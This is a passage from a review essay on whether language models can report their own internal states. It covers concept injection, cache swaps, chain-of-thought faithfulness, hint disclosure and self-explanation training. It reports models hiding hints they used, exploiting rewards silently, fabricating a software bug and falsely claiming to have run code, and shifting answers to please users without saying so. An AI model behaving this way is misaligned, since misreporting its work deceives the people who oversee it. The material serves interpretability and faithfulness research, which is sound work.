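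In that account, the model omitted information but did not give a false reason. The number 492 was in the text, where every layer could process it, so the disagreement was available when the model produced its reply. The case shows that a model may omit the source of its answer, but not that it was unable to report it.

Such descriptions can be wrong. The autoencoders in the study captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the states they described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often had the right theme but wrong details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, a description might include a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore look for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens and check them by other methods.

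Šekrst and Geld object that a vector can be rebuilt from a description that isn't true, and they apply this objection to a model that seems to recognise that it is being tested. The descriptions mention testing more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when researchers make the tests more realistic. But a state that merely registered artificial-sounding prompts would produce the same pattern, so these checks cannot establish that the model believes it is being tested.

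They also criticise Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for describing the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". They consider the technical paper more careful.

The objection is weaker in the tool case, because the tracing method does not depend on how the description is worded. The method supports the claim that an earlier answer produced the output, but not that the model distrusted the tool or meant to hide the disagreement.

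### Training models to describe their own processes

Split-brain patients can learn to work around the cut, as L.B. may have done by counting, but practice does not restore the severed fibres. The main difference in a model is that the connections are already there. If it explains addition wrongly because training never rewarded it for describing its own method, different training might improve the explanation.

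Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can describe how they make decisions. They first fine-tuned models to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they were choosing between. To take a simple case, a model choosing between flats might learn to score each one as

score = 0.6 × natural light + 0.3 × quiet + 0.1 × storage.

An accurate report would then give light twice the weight of quiet and six times the weight of storage. The models could report the weights they had learned, and they did so more accurately after further training on such reports. The improvement also carried over to other complex decisions, including ones the models had not learned through fine-tuning. The models had therefore probably not just memorised the right descriptions for the decisions used in training.

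Attention cannot read a model's parameters, so the models must have obtained the preference weights indirectly. They might use internal states that reflect the learned preferences, or infer the weights from the choices they would make among a few imaginary flats. Someone who knew a model's choices could make the same inference, so accurate reports alone do not establish privileged access.

Li and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe their internal workings, including what their features represent and which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. They used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of the same kinds.

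Training can also affect whether a model discloses information that is plainly available to it. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted conversations partway through a task, asked for a reflection on what was happening, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on Anthropic's ethical principles for it. They then gave the model 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the code. They asked for a short progress report but did not ask the model to reflect.

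After training, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. When the researchers removed 176 lens vectors for words such as "honestly" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. The same removal left the original model's score at 0.25, so the training had apparently worked by changing what was in the J-space. But the model only had to admit a fabrication that was already in the transcript. A model that had learned to do this might still describe incorrectly how it does addition.

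To train a model to describe its addition accurately, researchers would first have to know how it adds. Someone who judged the explanations only by how sensible they sounded would reward the model for saying that it carried the 1.

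## Experiments on whether models consult their earlier states

Changing a model's earlier states while keeping the text the same removes the outward cue, as closing her eyes did for D.R. Several experiments from 2026 show that models sometimes consult what they computed earlier. Other experiments show that models often fail to report a change, or report one but cannot name it.

### A word put in the model's mouth

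Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then prefilled the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

The model could have reached that verdict by working out afresh, from the text, what it would have said, or by consulting the prediction it had already computed. To distinguish between these, Lindsey used concept injection. He took the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread", subtracted its average state for other words, and added the resulting vector to the states at the sentence's tokens, before the prefill. The text stayed the same, but the model disowned "bread" less often and sometimes said it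 had intended the word.

He repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Three checks helped to rule out simpler explanations:

- He injected the vector for an unrelated word, in case any disturbance would make the model accept the prefill. The matching word had a larger effect.
- He injected the matching vector after the prefill, on the tokens of the question about whether it was an accident. This did not have a similar effect.
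- He asked the model to copy out the sentence, to make sure the injection had not simply overwritten it.

The second check is the most informative. If the model accepted "bread" merely because the concept was active while it was replying, the late injection should have worked too. The concept had to be present before the word appeared, as a real intention would have been.

The injection worked best slightly past the halfway point of Opus 4.1's layers. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of the other Claude models. Lindsey suggests that concordance heads, the kind that compared a banana with a colour, might check the prefilled word against the earlier prediction, but he did not test this.

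Instead of creating an intention, the vector may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. The copying test shows that the sentence's words were preserved, but it can't show whether their meaning was. In either case, the model's reply depended on an internal state that the text did not reveal.

When the model accepted the word, it could also invent a reason why the word had come to mind. Lindsey gives two examples but did not count how often this happened. In one example, the model confidently stated a plausible reason. In the other, it gave a bizarre reason for "bread" and then backed away from it. The invented reasons resemble the interpreter's, but the model, unlike the patient, was not cut off from the relevant state. It was wrong about "bread" because it consulted an internal state that Lindsey had altered.

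### An injection that survives only in the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, could detect an injection that had already ended. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They ran a fixed user message and a fixed reply through the model while adding a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers.
2. They removed the vector but kept the keys and values that the model had cached.
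3. They added a second user message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, and started its reply with "The answer is".
4. They read off the probability that the next word would be "yes".

The model generated no text while the vector was applied, and no intervention was active when it answered, so any effect on the answer had to come through the cache.

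At first, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2 percent without it and 0.3 percent with it. The researchers then added to the first message a document that explained janus's argument about the routes through a transformer and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With that document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one, averaged over nine concepts.

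The document contained no information about whether an injection had taken place, and it added no connection to the network. It changed how much the model used an existing connection. Explaining how a corpus callosum works could not have done the same for the patient, because his had been cut and the severed fibres could never be used. The clearest difference between the two cases is that the model still has a connection it sometimes uses.

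Injection shifted the model's answers to obvious questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, so it did not simply make the model say "yes" to everything. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect. Injection did shift answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may be that it makes the model less certain.

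The cache also held information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. Perfect identification would convey log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The document raised the information conveyed from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts raised it to 1.66. With that prompt, readings from the late layer identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". The signals weakened sharply in the last two or three layers, so the model's output conveyed less than its internal states did.

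The wording of the prompt affected accuracy in ways that are hard to explain. When the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without describing the injection, accuracy ranged from 68 to 84 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The highest score came when they added meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that they had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A model that fails with one prompt may therefore still be able to use the route.

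### Swapping the question behind an answer

Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced part of the cache. They gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct a system prompt that told it to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. They wrote eight pairs of questions, each with an open question and a specific one that had the same number of tokens. In the food pair, the open question asked the model to think of a food and the specific one asked it to describe haggis. They then overwrote the cached keys and values of the open question with those of the specific one.

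| What the model had answered | Verdict before the swap | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The open question, in its own words | Not prefilled | Prefilled, in 8 of 8 domains |
| The open question, after a prefill such as "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Not prefilled, in 5 of 5 domains |

The criterion for the first result is slightly generous, because a domain counted if the swap worked at any of the times the researchers tried. A swap at the first token of the answer worked in five of the eight domains. The second result covers only the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. In those domains, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" started between 56 and 99 percent. It fell below 1 percent in four of them and to 16 percent in the fifth, chemical elements.

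The swap still worked when the researchers waited until the answer was complete and the model was about to assess it. That timing shows when the model compares the question with the answer. Let *Q* be the cached states at the original question and *Q*′ the ones that replace them. The states at the answer, *A*(*Q*), come from a time when the model could still read *Q*. After a late swap, the cache contains

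*Q*′ and *A*(*Q*).

The verdict changed after the late swap, even though the swap leaves *A*(*Q*) unchanged. If the model had detected a mismatch while processing the answer, stored that finding in *A*(*Q*), and relied on it for the verdict, the verdict would have stayed the same. The model must therefore have processed *Q*′ after the swap and compared it with the answer when the task called for a verdict. The answer's states may contain other clues, but they did not determine the verdict.

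Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the states at the question as storing the model's intended topic. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than for the timing. Replacing all the cached states at the question changes both the question and the intention available to later positions. An outsider who saw the request "Describe haggis" followed by an answer about pizza would also suspect a prefill. The model may have consulted a stored plan or judged whether the answer suited the question. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" is better evidence of a stored prediction, since the model could still copy out the original sentence.

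### The attention heads that carry a report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, looked for the attention heads behind reports of injected concepts in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt listed ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or made no change, and the model had to give the altered token's label or answer "none". On average, the three models named the right token in 44, 54 and 66 percent of trials with an injection, while guessing among the ten would be right 10 percent of the time. These figures are for concepts the researchers chose because the models located them well. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, also wrongly named a token in 37 percent of the trials without an injection.

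In each model, one or two attention heads largely determined which token the model named. When the researchers injected a concept at one token but redirected these heads' attention to another, the model most often gave the second token's label. This is direct evidence that the model's reports relied on information retrieved by these heads.

A second group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported any change. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those they would have had without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even though the other heads still supplied the location. This shows that a functional disconnection can arise when information reaches the position where the model writes its report but another mechanism keeps it out of the answer.

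### How often models report an injection

Lindsey's best-known test had less favourable results. He told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if Claude gave a coherent reply that reported the injection before mentioning the concept and named the concept correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

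The injection in this test continued while the model replied, so the test concerns current states as much as earlier ones. One of the failures is closer to the split-brain case than any of the successes. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought, even though the injected state shaped its next words, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

An attempt to repeat the test on Llama 3.1 405B, using a compressed version of the model and only two concepts, produced no successes in 400 trials. That failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested the same model with 821 concepts and found that it could detect injections. The paper used looser criteria, however, counting detection of an injection separately from naming the injected concept.

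Training may account for some of the low rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined Google's Gemma 3 27B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Before that training, the model reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. The assistant version raised no false alarms but detected few real injections. When the researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose sixfold. They suggest that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this suppresses true reports along with false ones.

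| Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none | Reports one and names the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Not given separately | 0 of 100 | About 20% |
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 53.9% | 0 of 30 | Up to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 31.7% | 0 of 50 | Up to 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
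| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

Lederman and Mahowald's figures are for the best layer in each column and leave out incoherent replies, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Smaller models can fail completely at reporting changes to their internal states. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal states of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their answers scored 0.5007. Yet linear probes on the same states, which he tested in two of the models, detected the alterations with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy. A model he fine-tuned to report such changes got all 200 test trials right, even though the trials used alterations that were not in its training data.

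That is a functional disconnection, and the fine-tuned model could use the information after training. Even without this training, Qwen2.5-7B showed a partial sign of using it. It gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question every time, but it reported lower confidence when Ferrara had altered its states.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected representation of pain. The injection changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could decode the representation at the point where the answer formed. But the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. After training, the model could name the state without error.

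These failures are compatible with the successes Zou and colleagues found in models of similar size. Zou and colleagues chose the layers, strengths and concepts that worked best, while Ferrara tested many kinds of alteration and asked different questions. The contrast suggests that small models can use the route under favourable conditions but usually don't.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

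Lederman and Mahowald studied cases where models detected an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 74.8 percent of Qwen3 235B's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3 percent. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect related words instead, such as "sea" for "ocean".

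Two further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming it. When the researchers put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The researchers conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is, with continued injection pushing the guess towards the right word.

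The model has a real signal that something happened, and it fills in the rest with what is typical. The patient whose body stood up on command also had good evidence that something had happened, and he gave an ordinary reason for it. The model therefore resembles the interpreter more closely than it would if it had failed completely.

Even the detection is less specific than it looks. At one setting, Qwen3 under injection also agreed 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it agreed with either of these statements, so a general tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the effect.

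In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they injected nothing and only changed the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often still reported an injection. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not distinguish a changed prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect irregularity in general and may have no special ability to monitor their own states.

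That is a strong objection to calling the ability introspection, but a weaker one to the claim that models use the route. A strange prompt also produces strange internal states, so a detector that reads those states would respond to strange prompts as well as injections. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the text was the same with and without the injection, so the difference in the answers had to come from the cached states, however the model interpreted them.

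Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that the cache preserves the concept's identity, but this does not settle the dispute about naming either. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an injected concept can persist and influence a later choice without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

### From injected states to ordinary explanations

An injected vector may be unusually easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. The vector was four times as large as a typical state. The model, which had completed pretraining but not the later training as an assistant, was right 89.6 percent of the time.

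They also tested earlier versions of the model, with a linear probe for comparison. Guessing would give 11.1 percent.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | Not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

An untrained network already passed some trace of the injection to later positions. Success in this task may therefore require little more than detecting a large disturbance that the architecture spreads without training. Rubin and colleagues argue that success doesn't show a general ability to report on internal computation. Even in the released model, accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when they injected the vector a few layers later.

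Some evidence suggests that the same mechanisms handle natural states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also help to report signals that arise within the model. The signals in that study were simple and low-level, very different from a reason for an answer.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that ordinary training gives models no feedback about their internal states. He trained models to answer checkable questions about their natural states, such as which expert the router had ranked highest for a particular word. One model had 256 experts per layer, so a guess would almost always be wrong. The models learned to answer, which suggests that they can report natural states as well as injected ones. But they needed training to do so, and most models get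 no training of this kind.

Explaining an ordinary answer is also harder than detecting an injection. When a model answers "Austin" to a question about Dallas, the state that represents Texas is expected, so an anomaly detector would have nothing to flag. To explain the answer from that state, the model would have to find the state among many others, put its content into words and connect it to the answer. The prefill experiments come closest to everyday use, because people prefill models' turns, but they only require the model to classify the prefilled text as intended or unintended.

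A direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment, which none of the experiments above did. Researchers could let the model answer "Austin", replace the cached "Texas" with "California" without changing the text, and then ask "Why Austin?" If the explanation mentioned California, that would be good evidence that the model had consulted the cache. An explanation that mentioned Texas would be harder to interpret, because the model could have worked out Texas again from the text.

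## What an explanation can infer from text already written

A language model can often explain its answer correctly without using any internal record of how it produced it. By the time a user asks why, the question and the answer are in the text, sometimes with written reasoning in between. Each token of the explanation depends on all of it:

probability of the explanation = *p*(*e*₁ | *T*) × *p*(*e*₂ | *T*, *e*₁) × *p*(*e*₃ | *T*, *e*₁, *e*₂) × …

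where *T* is the text so far and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the tokens of the explanation. Anyone who read the Dallas conversation could answer "Why Austin?" by saying that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. The model can work out the same reply in the same way.

The patient's left hemisphere did something similar when it saw the left hand pointing at a shovel and inferred a reason, as did J.W. when he read "Texas" off his own drawing. But the patient with the shovel could see only the result of his right hemisphere's choice, while a model's text usually contains the cause as well. "Dallas" is in the question, as if the experimenters had left the snow scene on the table. Inference from the text is therefore much more reliable for a model than it was for the patient. It fails mainly when the real cause was unusual, because a reader would guess the usual one. For example,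 a reader would guess that a model added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, when it actually used a different method.

### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

Reasons that a model writes after an answer cannot have caused that answer. Chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer, but it doesn't always. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on an assistant with 175 billion parameters. The researchers had it reason through multiple-choice questions from eight tests, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. If the model gave the same answer with none of the reasoning, the reasoning had probably made no difference.

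The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three tests of school-level science. It also raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28 to 43 percent, while accuracy on the easiest science questions stayed at 96 percent. But reasoning can affect answers without improving them much. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning affected the answers more than it did on any other test except algebra, yet accuracy rose only from 42 to 43 percent.

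Lanham and colleagues use "post-hoc" for reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is fixed, even if the answer comes later on the page. Barez and colleagues describe an example from the Anthropic research that traced "Texas" on the way to "Austin". The model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote several steps leading to 4, including one that gave a cosine as 0.8. When the researchers traced its internal features, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, so the hint had determined both the answer and the steps written before it.

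### Hints that models use and do not mention

Researchers can introduce a known influence on a model's answer and check whether its explanation includes it, much as Gazzaniga and LeDoux chose the pictures. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the position and gave reasons for whichever option the models had picked.

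Later studies mostly plant a more obvious hint, such as a statement that the answer is C. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes out the usual measure, which amounts to

disclosure rate = answers that switched to the hinted option and credit the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option.

Yanda Chen and colleagues used this approach in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in about 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. The researchers also trained models that could earn rewards by exploiting a hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

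Models make these omissions even though a hint in the prompt is available to every layer, whereas the snow scene never reached the patient's left hemisphere. Some models have even written "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because a model can switch answers by chance. If 20 of 100 switches would have happened without the hint, a model that disclosed every real influence would score only 80 percent. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but chance switches could hardly explain a rate as low as 25 percent.

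Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 percent of the runs with hints. The models disclosed the hint at rates from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's maker and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Whether a model discloses hints therefore seems to depend more on how its developers trained it than on its basic architecture.

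A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suspects that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Final answers may also omit the hint simply because they are short. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint acknowledged. If the system then removes the reasoning, the model can't use it in later explanations either.

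The figures also depend on the classification method. In related work, Young applied three such methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall disclosure rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

In the newest study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, with identical wording. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

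Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than most earlier studies. It was not enough for the reasoning to mention the user's views. It had to state a decision to tailor the answer to them. The share of answers that followed the user's views without saying so is then

unstated following = share that followed × (1 − share of those that stated the decision).

If half of the answers followed the user's views and 40 percent of those stated the decision, the share of all answers that followed the user's views without stating the decision would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent.

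All 15 models stated their decision to follow the user's views less often when the evidence came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer those views. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Unstated following was also more common with tool results, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. Pooled across the models, 43 to 58 percent of answers followed the user's views in every condition. The same words were equally available to the network and influenced answers from both places, but the models reported that influence much less often when the words came from a tool. The rates also depend on the judge, and a second judge model found more stated decisions for all 15 models.

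Before a model has written any reasoning, its internal states may show that it will use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes on those early states were as good at predicting hint use as a language model that read the complete reasoning. This suggests that the hint has often left a detectable trace by then, though it doesn't prove that the decision was already final.

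### Errors that later text defends

When a model writes a wrong word, that word becomes part of the text it uses to produce the rest. In most writing, the sentences after a claim support it, so a model that has learned to continue text may do the same. Lanham and colleagues tested this by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning and having it continue. In one problem, 30 percent of a people called the Huhulians own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2 percent of all Huhulians own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The question still contained the right figure, and the correct answer of 7.2 percent was slightly closer to 6 than the one the model chose.

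The model can also make the first mistake itself, as when GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" and then argued for Mia Sara. If someone asks about the mistake and the model defends it, it adds more text that supports the mistake, and its next reply has to fit both the mistake and the defence.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a case where Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and stuck to the claim when the user asked about it. The researchers had also trained a second role in the same network, called the observer, to answer questions about the assistant. The observer correctly identified the claim as false. The network could evidently work out that the claim was false, so a lack of information does not explain the assistant's reply. The observer may have answered correctly because it speaks in the third person and has no earlier statements of its own to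 defend, but its training may matter just as much.

Text written after an error doesn't always build on it. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in their reasoning and silently correct it. In one example, a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses 13 for that side when adding up all three. Someone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer. The model must have got the 13 from some computation it didn't write down.

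### Comparing a model with an outside reader

If a model's explanations draw on its internal states, they should contain information that an outsider could not infer from the same text. Researchers test this by giving the same transcript or training examples to another model or a simple classifier. If the outsider predicts or explains the model's behaviour as well as the model does, the experiment provides no evidence of privileged access.

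Felix Binder and colleagues made this test well known in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be. Another model, trained on the first one's behaviour, predicted that behaviour less accurately. However, as Singh and colleagues point out, the first model could have worked out its reply and then read off the second character. Doing this requires the first model's weights, which the other model lacks, but no memory of an earlier state.

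The other model might also have done worse merely because it was a different kind of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, allowed for this by including near-twins among their 21 open models, such as copies of OLMo trained from different random starting points. They used pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

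direct preference = ln *P*(sentence 1) − ln *P*(sentence 2)

stated preference = how strongly the model favours sentence 1 when asked which is better English

The models' stated preferences did not match their own direct preferences better than those of a near-twin, as they should have if the models consulted their own probabilities when answering. Even within one model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result on news, Wikipedia, nonsense sentences and random words.

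This is strong evidence that the models did not report their own probabilities. But the researchers asked about English, not about the models, and a model can answer such questions well from what it has learned about grammar. We can therefore infer little from this result about questions such as "Why did you choose that?".

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh and colleagues, re-examined a study in which models received a false statement, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict a label for how strongly their own internal states favoured "Paris" or "Rome". Singh and colleagues used simple classifiers as outside predictors and gave them only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed those vectors.

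| Label to predict | Llama 3 70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Strength of the false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The researchers calculated the labels from internal states, but an outsider could predict them at least as accurately without access to those states. Singh and colleagues suggest that knowing how common the names are may be enough.

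Other studies also found little or no advantage for self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other predicted its own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's predictions about itself had a correlation-like score of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The average of other models' predictions scored 0.35, against 0.24 for the model's own, but this comparison is less informative because averaging many predictions removes noise.

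Whether a model's description of itself ties with another model's description of it can depend on how researchers match the information behind the two. *The Quine Test* (2026) measured how faithfully a description of a model's preferences reproduced its choices. A model's free description of itself scored 0.904, while another model's description, based on a list of 90 observed choices, scored 0.771. When the first model described itself from the same list with the same prompt, it scored 0.781. Authorship made almost no difference once the information was equal, but the matched comparison left out the free description, which had scored highest, so it can't show where that description's extra accuracy came from.

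### Explanations that beat the outsider

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an advantage for models' own explanations. They gave 18 models cases such as a patient who might have heart disease and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other models then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

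gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rose from 70 to 78 percent, the gain would be 8 / 30, or about 27 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 36.5 percent. Explanations by other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model violated that reasonable-sounding principle by swerving into the men.

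The average advantage suggests that the models' explanations contained something specific to those models, though not necessarily a record of the particular decision. A model that generally relies heavily on age may also tend to mention age in its explanations, because both tendencies come from the same weights.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses questions more like ordinary follow-ups. The researchers asked about completed transcripts, for instance whether the assistant had changed its moral judgement to please the user. The scores below give the chance that a method rates a random case of the behaviour above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

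| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after similar training | 0.877 |
| A more capable outside model with the transcript | 0.828 |
| The assistant, without such training | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

Without special training, the assistant gave less accurate answers about its own behaviour than an outsider did. With training, the same network was more accurate than the outsider. The researchers attribute this partly to the observer's access to the assistant's weights and internal states. Comparing it with the two trained outsiders may overstate the value of that access, because their scores were very low. They did worse than the outsider without this training, so they may have been weak at the task or harmed by the training. The trained network's lead over the best outsider is smaller,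 at 0.907 to 0.828, and that outsider had no comparable training.

An earlier result from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. With 0.8 percent of the training examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89 percent of its final performance at explaining itself, depending on the measure. Qwen3-8B reached 24 to 66 percent of its own final performance at explaining Llama.

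### When behaviour changes but the training labels do not

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, compared a model with an earlier version of itself. They trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. The training labels described the original model's behaviour and stayed fixed. A second part of the training penalised changes in behaviour, but the behaviour still drifted, so some labels no longer described the current model.

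Where the trained model's old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time on exam questions with hints, 82 percent on moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63 percent on refusals. A model that had only memorised the labels would have described its old behaviour. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the original model better.

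The labels did not have to come from the same model. Guo and colleagues replaced them all with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's only 53 percent of the time. The accuracy of the trained Qwen's explanations fell from 88 to 69 percent, but the explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than that of Llama or the original Qwen.

They also taught a model to answer questions made of nonsense words, without training it to explain those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5 percent of the questions. A version that had not learned the nonsense answers predicted the model's behaviour only at chance, but it had never had any information about that behaviour. The comparison shows that the explanations reflected what the model had newly learned, but not that a well-informed outsider would have failed.

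Activation patching gives better evidence of an internal connection. The researchers copied states from one question to another and measured the effects on the answer and the explanation. Across layers and positions, the two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to rely on many of the same states as the answer.

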